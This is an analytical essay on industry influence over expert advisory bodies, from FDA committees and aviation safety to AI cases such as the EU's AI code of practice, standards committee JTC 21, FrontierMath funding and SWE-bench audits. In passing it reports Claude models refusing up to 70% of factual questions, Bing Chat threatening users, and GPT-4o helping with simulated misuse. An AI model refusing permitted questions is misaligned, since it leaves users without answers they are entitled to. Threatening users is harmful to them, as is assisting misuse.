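Lurie and colleagues reply that seven of the 16 committees they studied kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, so the FDA could find independent experts if it tried harder. Their point about numbers is fair, but it doesn't show whether those committees gave equally good advice, or whether independent experts are as easy to find in every specialty. Conflict rates ranged from 10% on the reproductive health drugs committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee.

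Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, describes research arguing that conflicts have little practical effect on vote outcomes. That can be true even if ties affect how individuals vote, as in the 10 to 2 version of the invented vote, where the outcome stayed the same.

It is also unclear how often the committees' advice was bad for patients, which anyone alleging capture must first show. Researchers could check whether drugs that were recommended only because of votes from members with ties later caused more harm, but such votes are rare, so the study would need many years of records. The panels don't look especially lenient compared with the agency they advise. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that when the FDA and its advisers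 disagreed, the FDA was more often the one favouring approval.

### The people who speak to the committees

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' ties affect their votes. The evidence of a link between money and support for a drug is clearest for the patients, doctors and campaigners who can speak during the public part of a meeting but don't vote. Speakers with financial ties were consistently more likely to support the drug, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1.

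Lurie and colleagues counted 47 speakers whom companies had flown to meetings. Again, this doesn't mean that companies bought anyone's opinion. A company will naturally pay the travel costs of patients whom its drug has helped, and those patients are probably sincere. The harm is that the committee hears from a selected group, because patients whom the drug made ill have no company to pay for their travel.

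Such ties are common. Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* reports that 43% of public speakers at 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023 declared a conflict of interest. Gentilini and colleagues put the figure at 25% across the studies they reviewed. They also note that several studies found fewer conflicts among members after Congress tightened the rules in 2007, but no similar decline among speakers.

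Companies can also have indirect ties to the members who represent the public. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. (Kanter published the 2014 study as Pham-Kanter.) At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies that year. At 11%, the group's donors included the maker of the drug under review.

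Representatives often didn't disclose these links at the meetings. The FDA's form concentrates on direct payments and puts everything else under "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't measure whether the links affected any votes. They probably underestimate how common the links are, because they counted a group as having no drug company donors if they couldn't identify its donors.

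### Medical guidelines

Expert groups also write guidelines on which treatments doctors should use. Camilla Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled the research on conflicts of interest in these guidelines for the *BMJ* in 2020. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* reports their finding that guidelines whose authors had conflicts of interest were an estimated 1.26 times as likely to recommend a treatment. The 95% interval was 0.93 to 1.69, so the true effect could be a 69% increase or no increase.

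The review also covered advisory committee reports, for which the estimate was 1.20 (interval 0.99 to 1.45). The estimates for opinion articles and narrative reviews of research were in the same direction. For all four kinds of document combined, the estimate was again 1.26, and the interval (1.09 to 1.44) excluded 1, the value for no effect. Most of the underlying studies couldn't rule out other explanations, such as differences between the treatments.

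Undisclosed ties may make the difference look smaller than it is. According to the same article on guidelines, a 2019 review found that 32% of guideline authors had financial conflicts they hadn't disclosed. If researchers count these people as independent, the group they use for comparison also includes authors with ties.

### Genetically engineered crops at the National Academies

The US National Academies, a private institution that Congress chartered, appoint committees of scientists to advise the government. A 1997 law allows someone with a conflict of interest to serve only if the Academies decide that the conflict is unavoidable and promptly make it public. In 2016 a committee of 20 published a report on genetically engineered crops, which stated that the committee "did not identify any conflicts of interest among its members".

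Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies’ genetically engineered crop study*, checked patents, published papers and CVs, and found financial conflicts for six of the 20 committee members. Five had received research money from companies, and five held or had applied for patents on engineered crops. All the interests they found favoured the technology. Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, a campaign group critical of the technology.

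The two researchers used somewhat stricter standards than the Academies did. They looked back three years, while the Academies asked mainly about current interests, and they set no minimum value for investments. These differences have limited effect because the researchers had no access to members' investments, and five of the six members had a patent or company funding while the committee was at work. Those interests appear to count under the Academies' own rules.

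This is strong evidence that disclosure failed, but not of capture. Krimsky and Schwab didn't test whether the report's conclusions were wrong or whether the six members had changed them. They point out that these six provided all the committee's expertise in plant biotechnology, molecular biology, plant breeding, weed science and food science, and may have written whole chapters. If the Academies couldn't find independent experts in those subjects, they could have called the conflicts unavoidable, disclosed them and kept the same committee.

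The process also made it awkward to object to a colleague's membership. Members discussed one another's conflicts of interest at their first meeting, after the Academies had announced their names, and few scientists will tell a colleague they have just met that she should leave the panel.

An earlier and much broader review had a similar gap. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group, examined 21 of the Academies' committees and found that at least 56 of 320 experts had a relevant financial tie in the previous five years (Schmidt, 2006, in *Research Issues*). The group found no evidence that the ties had altered any conclusions, but Merrill Goozner, who helped write the review, asked whether they made committees "less bold". Such an effect would be very hard to detect, because a slightly overcautious report need not contain any errors.

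### Expert groups in the EU

The European Commission had 672 active expert groups in February 2023. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2023) examines how the Commission should take advice on enforcing its law on online platforms. It draws on interviews with current and former members of several advisory bodies, and with officials and specialists in public participation.

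Vergnolle recommends a group of about 30, made up of independent experts, civil society organisations, national regulators and the Commission. The group would exclude the companies that the law regulates. Yet her interviews suggest that excluding companies won't do much to limit their influence. Citing one interview, she writes that powerful interest groups often bypass public consultations and lobby the institutions directly. Other interviewees told her that answering a consultation can take more time and effort than a small organisation has. She recommends that experts in the group be able to ask for compensation.

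These impressions from people who know the system well are useful for understanding what attendance lists leave out. They are less useful for judging how industry members affect a group's advice, because Vergnolle did not compare the advice of groups with and without companies. She wanted to help civil society take part, and looked for common ground among her interviewees.

### The case for cooperation: aviation

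The best-known success is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which American airlines, aircraft makers, pilots' unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formed in the late 1990s. Its members study what causes accidents, choose the measures likely to save the most lives, and mostly adopt them voluntarily. They set out to cut the risk of death on commercial flights by 80% within ten years. The FAA reports that the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

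The FAA belongs to the team, so this assessment isn't independent. The fall in deaths was real, since an airliner crash in the United States is almost impossible to hide, but it is much harder to tell how much of the fall the team caused. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations. One of the team's first measures was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and the FAA made that equipment compulsory during the same period. The starting point was also unusually bad, with 340 people killed in two crashes in 1996, so some improvement was likely whatever anyone did.

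The end point also matters. If the count had run for another year, it would have included the February 2009 crash of a commuter plane near Buffalo, which killed 50 people, and the record would have looked worse. Fatal crashes are so rare that a single one can change the figures a lot.

Even so, the team probably deserves much of the credit. The companies' engineers and pilots knew how crews really used their equipment, and the companies could carry out the recommendations themselves. Their interests also matched the public's unusually well, because a crash at one airline frightens passengers away from all of them.

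The same industry did much worse when a company helped to judge its own product. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the plane's flight-control software, and that the arrangement had weakened the FAA's oversight. Boeing had a schedule to keep and a competitor to catch up with, pressures that didn't affect the airlines' discussions of how to avoid flying into mountains.

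### What could carry over to AI

The finding about exclusive ties is probably the most useful one for AI panels. A seat on one developer's advisory board deserves more suspicion than occasional work for several developers, and a panel can easily ask on its declaration form which of these an expert has. But an FDA committee usually considers one company's drug at a time, so competitors may want it to fail. Ties to several developers are less reassuring when an AI panel considers a question on which they all want the same answer.

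The evidence on speakers and advocacy groups should also apply to AI panels, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine, and critics of the UN panel have already raised similar concerns about its donors. An AI panel with strict rules for its members could still hear mostly from witnesses whom developers had chosen or paid for.

The size of the effects may not carry over to AI panels. A drug's maker has to run trials and submit the results to the FDA, so committee members with and without ties judge broadly the same evidence. AI panels often see only what developers choose to show them. A researcher who studied AI experts' votes the way Pham-Kanter studied the FDA's could find no bias and still miss the most important form of influence, which is developers' control over the evidence.

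She would also have very little data. It took almost 16,000 public votes to detect an odds ratio of 1.49. The UN panel reports a broad consensus instead of individual votes, and there are too few large developers for its members to face the same question hundreds of times. Even the American record may soon stop growing. American Action Forum's *Federal Advisory Committees Health Expertise at Risk, Public Trust in Decline* reports that the FDA's leaders want to stop asking outside experts to vote on individual drugs.

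Aviation's success depends even more on conditions specific to the industry. Airlines can agree on what counts as a fatal crash, and they have a long record of crashes to learn from. AI developers have no agreed measure of whether their models are becoming safer, and the disasters that worry experts most haven't happened yet. Developers could still cooperate on hazards they all want to avoid, but deciding whether a particular model is safe to release is much more like certifying the 737 MAX.

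## What has happened in AI assessments where companies took part?

No AI panel has a voting record like the FDA committees', so the evidence comes from individual cases. None of them shows what would have happened if the companies had stayed out. Two of the best-documented cases involve writing rules rather than assessing models, but they are relevant because the rules determine which risks a developer has to assess and whether an outsider checks the work.

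### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act describes the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. According to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, 13 experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants gave feedback. Bengio was one of the chairs. Signing the code is voluntary, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* describes it as guidance that adds no new legal obligations.

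Developers had closer contact with the drafters of the AI Code of Practice than anyone else did. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says developers had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, which other participants did not attend. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, published a report on the drafting. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes their claim that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and used them to weaken the rules.

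Companies lobbied against strict rules in the EU's AI Act Code of Practice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach". Another lobbying paper, in the German parliament's register, complains of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" (*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*).

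The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in March 2025, was weaker in ways that matter for assessment. The human rights group WITNESS objected in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that, among other things, the draft moved away from outside evaluation by default and defined systemic risk in a way that developers could easily get around.

Given that order of events, the companies likely had some influence. It is unclear how much of that influence came from the workshops, because the companies were also lobbying in other ways at the time. So was the American government, whose mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The companies would have kept lobbying even if the chairs had never met them.

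EU officials denied that they had watered down the code under industry pressure, according to Dawn. The chairs' best-known defence doesn't answer this complaint because it came earlier. In November 2024, Bengio and another chair, Nuria Oliver, argued that the first draft would make developers, most of them from outside Europe, follow some basic rules and reduce risks they were uniquely placed to address.

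The final code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, kept the requirement for outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must use independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or unless the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is a weakness because the developer runs the search.

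Most of the large American developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal suggests that the text did not give the companies everything they wanted, though the others may have got enough.

Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that civil society groups were divided. Some accused the AI Office and the drafters of giving American companies privileged access. Others praised the process as inclusive but found it hard to keep up with its pace and technical demands. Equal access would not have solved that problem, because a large company can meet those demands more easily than a charity can.

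The case shows only that companies had better access than their critics, that they asked for weaker rules, and that one draft became weaker. It does not meet Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture, because it lacks a clear account of what the public interest required and evidence that the companies, rather than Washington or the Commission's own worries about competitiveness, caused the change.

### The European standards committee

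The EU's AI Act leaves many details about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to JTC 21, a committee run by two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Once the European Commission has accepted one of the committee's standards and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

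The committee doesn't publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people described as members, by themselves or by others, and found 143. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies. Corporate Europe Observatory also counted the members of three national committees, which work out their countries' positions.

| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
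|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people identified) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| UK (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands (52 members) | 30 people, or 58% | Not given | Not given |

The 55% figure counts consultants with the companies. Without them, companies had 38% of the identified members. Consultants don't have to reveal their clients, and some insiders suspect that large companies pay them to speak in countries where the companies have no office. This may be true of some of the 24 consultants, but it's unclear from the count how many.

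The sample is also incomplete, because the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Consultants are probably overrepresented in it, because they are more likely than civil servants to use LinkedIn to find clients and so to mention the committee there. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

The European Commission has given two different accounts of who takes part in the committee. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire the committee had launched in March 2025.

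Both statements could be true. The membership may have changed, and a self-employed consultant could call herself independent in a questionnaire while a campaign group counts her with industry. The Commission doesn't give the response rate in its letter. It admits that it has no official figures and that the membership list on the committee's internal platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

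The national standards bodies cast the votes, which matter more than seats. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they can't vote. A multinational can join the national committee in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries make much the same point in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a delegation's head has to present the position that the national committee has agreed.

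### A dispute that the companies mostly lost

A dispute over quality management is more informative about the committee than the head counts are, because its outcome is known. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for keeping their products within the rules. An expert who sat on both the European committee and its international counterpart told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed hard to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The same Microsoft employee edited both that standard and the European one.

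JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, objected that the international standard was about an organisation and its processes, while the Act is about products. Another difference was that the Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, while "risk" in the international standard meant risk to the organisation. A company following the standard could therefore have weighed harm to people's rights against its own lost profit.

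The European Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable. The committee went through it line by line, kept what fitted and rewrote the rest. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has now cited EN 18286:2026, a European standard for quality management, as the first harmonised standard to support the EU AI Act.

The companies failed to get their preferred text despite their numbers, their experience and their editor, probably in large part because the Commission could refuse a standard. Seven Commission officials observed the committee's work, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission also chose to do the final review itself. For earlier standards it had used the consultancy EY, which has staff on JTC 21 and clients in the industry.

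Still, the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that delay was the aim. No document shows this, but a company that wants a rule delayed benefits from a long dispute, regardless of who wins.

International standards also reach Europe by a less visible route, through adoption by CEN and CENELEC. The *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), coordinated by the European trade union federation ETUC, reviewed the 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published by June 2025 and found that most were adopted from the international bodies. Several cover terminology and frameworks, where copying is sensible. But people who lack the resources to follow the international committee join at the European stage, after others have settled the definitions.

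Corporate Europe Observatory wants the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which cover conflicts of interest, balance and publication. The Commission replies that the conflict rules would shut out AI developers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good reason not to exclude people, but it doesn't justify leaving their employers unnamed. In her letter of 30 April 2026 to the Commission, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission's answers had clarified its role. She also wrote that "important issues remain to be addressed", above all transparency (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

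The legal scholar Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw want the Commission, rather than the committee, to oversee the writing of the most contested standards, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission has preferred to widen the existing process. Its proposed law would increase participation by small firms, researchers and civil society, and make harmonised standards free to read, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*.

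### Who paid for FrontierMath

A company can also take part in an assessment by paying for the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, released a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its problems, which were unpublished so that models could not have been trained on them. The first version of the accompanying paper did not mention that OpenAI had funded the work.

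Epoch added an acknowledgement on 20 December 2024. That day, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. A month later, a contractor who had worked for Epoch publicly complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that this had been a mistake. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had promised not to train on them, but only verbally. Epoch said it was preparing another set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

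In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch offered explanations other than cheating for the gap between this result and OpenAI's from December: OpenAI may have let the model use more computing power, the two tests used different selections of problems, and the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested.

Epoch's admission is very strong evidence that OpenAI's role stayed hidden, but nobody has shown that the money distorted a score. Even without training on the problems, a developer that has them could test several versions of a model, or several ways of running it, and announce only the best result. Its rivals couldn't do the same, so it would have an unfair advantage even if everyone kept their promises.

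OpenAI's money also paid for a harder mathematics test than most researchers were using, and Epoch might not have been able to afford it otherwise. The harm came from the contract's terms. If Epoch had named its funder at the start and kept the solutions to itself, readers could have had the same benchmark with far fewer doubts about it.

### Authors with company ties

Policymakers also rely on papers by academics, whose ties to companies may be less obvious. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by 17 researchers, argued that major policy commitments should require a high standard of evidence of risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that five of the 17 had ties to for-profit companies, which the article did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies such as World Labs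 and Databricks.

In October 2024, the article's publishers added a note saying that several authors had affiliations beyond the universities listed, and that the article reflected only their personal views. The note still didn't name the companies. Casper and colleagues report no other reply.

They call the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests a motive they can't demonstrate. Readers could have found most of these jobs with a quick search, but they shouldn't have to research 17 biographies to learn that some of the people asking for more evidence before regulation work for companies it would affect.

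There is no evidence that the five changed the article's argument. The other 12 signed the same text, which also called for incident reporting, outside testing and monitoring, measures that not all developers welcome. Casper and colleagues also have a position to defend, because their paper argues that demands for evidence can delay the rules that would produce it. They have a good example in Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so researchers lost the chance to learn from it.

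### The UN panel's evidence

The UN panel's first report shows how developers can influence an assessment without anyone on the panel acting improperly. According to Tucker and colleagues, the report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. Tucker and colleagues give as examples benchmark scores and an estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI agents can complete to double.

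The inconsistency is real but hard to avoid, because developers hold most of the results on the newest models. The critics' term "developer-adjacent" also covers varied sources, as the two examples show. A company that announces its own benchmark score chooses the test and the conditions. Estimates of task length often come from METR, which depends on developers for early access but publishes its methods and has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning.

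Their more useful point is that the panel should explain how it corrects for the source of its evidence. The panel could label each claim about capabilities to show whether the developer alone produced the result, an outsider reproduced it, or an outsider ran the test from the start. This would take little effort, and readers could see at once how much of a chapter relied on companies' word.

The panel's company members probably aren't the cause, since a panel of only university professors would have faced the same shortage of independent results. Tucker and colleagues also note that the report gives much more space to catastrophic risks from the most advanced models than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, and they object to academics' influence as much as companies'.

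### Errors that developers helped to find

The clearest benefits come from companies doing tedious work that outsiders can't afford to do. SWE-bench, a benchmark that academics released in 2023, uses automated tests to check whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. In 2024 OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and paid 93 programmers to review 1,699 of its problems. Based on their reviews, OpenAI discarded about 68% of the problems, usually because the description was too vague or the tests could reject a correct repair. It selected 500 of the remaining problems to make SWE-bench Verified, which other developers adopted.

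OpenAI had a stake in the result, because its GPT-4o model solved 33% of the new set, compared with 16% of the old one. The correction was still probably right, because a test that fails correct answers understates what a model can do, and for a safety assessor, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. OpenAI also published the programmers' judgements so others could check them, and rival models benefited from the fairer tests too.

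The new set also had faults. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited it in 2026 and concluded that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500) had tests that would reject some correct solutions. They also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

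Those 138 problems were ones that models had failed, which limits what the audit could find. Tests that reject good repairs turn up mostly among problems that models fail, while tests that accept bad repairs turn up mostly among problems they appear to solve. An audit of the failures will therefore find reasons to raise scores and very few to lower them. This doesn't make OpenAI's findings wrong, and its admission that models had seen some problems counts against its own past scores. But an independent auditor should have looked at a sample of the successes as well.

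In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards switched off, and both published the results. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

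This exercise is the closest AI equivalent to how TEAP's experts from rival firms checked one another. But both companies risked little, because the models were already on sale and the results couldn't delay a launch. Repeating the exercise with an unreleased model would be much harder, though assessors most need the results before release.

### What companies tell American regulators

Before the recent statistical work, researchers mostly studied industry influence on AI policy by asking people about it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems governments discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information.

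These interviews are a good guide to where to look, but they can't show how often methods such as agenda-setting work. They record the impressions of a small group, and an expert may name agenda-setting because everyone in the field talks about it.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of what scholars call information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. If this happens, it should show in the public comments that American agencies usually invite before they make a rule. The researchers collected 40 requests for comment on AI from ten federal agencies. After removing comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and some other material, they had 2,664 comments left, of which 709 came from businesses.

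They used an AI model to extract every source cited in the comments, and tested its accuracy against 4,813 hand-marked passages. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. A second model helped sort the difficult cases, and people sorted those where its confidence was low. The comparisons adjust for the length of each comment, the request it answered, and organisations that commented many times.

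Businesses cited sources less often than every other kind of organisation did. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, and a university's had nearly ten.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times |
| Government body | 2.15 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times |
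| Individual | 0.62 times |

The gap was widest for research articles. Universities cited about eight times as many as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited more legal and government sources than their members. A company may leave the legal argument to its association and write about its own experience.

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies have done in public health consultations, but found no reliable difference. About half of business comments cited the company's own material, but so did many comments from universities and campaign groups. Thirty-eight organisations, ten of them businesses, produced 55% of all such citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was preprints (papers that had not yet been peer reviewed),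 compared with 38.5% for universities.

The study concludes that there is little sign of information capture through public comments alone. That fits its figures, but citations are a poor measure of what companies know, because so much of it is unpublished. A comment that described ten serious failures of a model without citing anything would be more useful to a regulator than a long list of papers, but the study would count it as having no evidence.

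They also go too far in calling their results "clear evidence" that businesses act as advocates for particular policies. They didn't record what any comment argued for, as they acknowledge, or why it cited a source. They also couldn't measure whether the comments changed a rule, since many of the requests haven't led to one. They mention Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Businesses can also reach policymakers in other ways, such as lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

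### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare AI assessments made with industry experts to those made without them. The closest comparison is between two results for the same system, such as OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3, but those two tests differed in much more than who ran them.

The International AI Safety Report could provide a better comparison with little extra work. It sends companies a consolidated draft and is then revised. If both versions were kept, independent specialists could compare the changed passages, without knowing which version came first, and judge which was more accurate and which was milder. If company comments mainly correct errors, the later version should be more accurate and its findings about as severe.

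The writers would have to separate the companies' comments from everyone else's, because all the reviewers see the draft at about the same stage. They could send companies a random half of the sections first and the rest once the specialists had finished. A report has perhaps 20 or 30 sections, so the result would be imprecise, and a company that knew about the experiment might behave better than usual.
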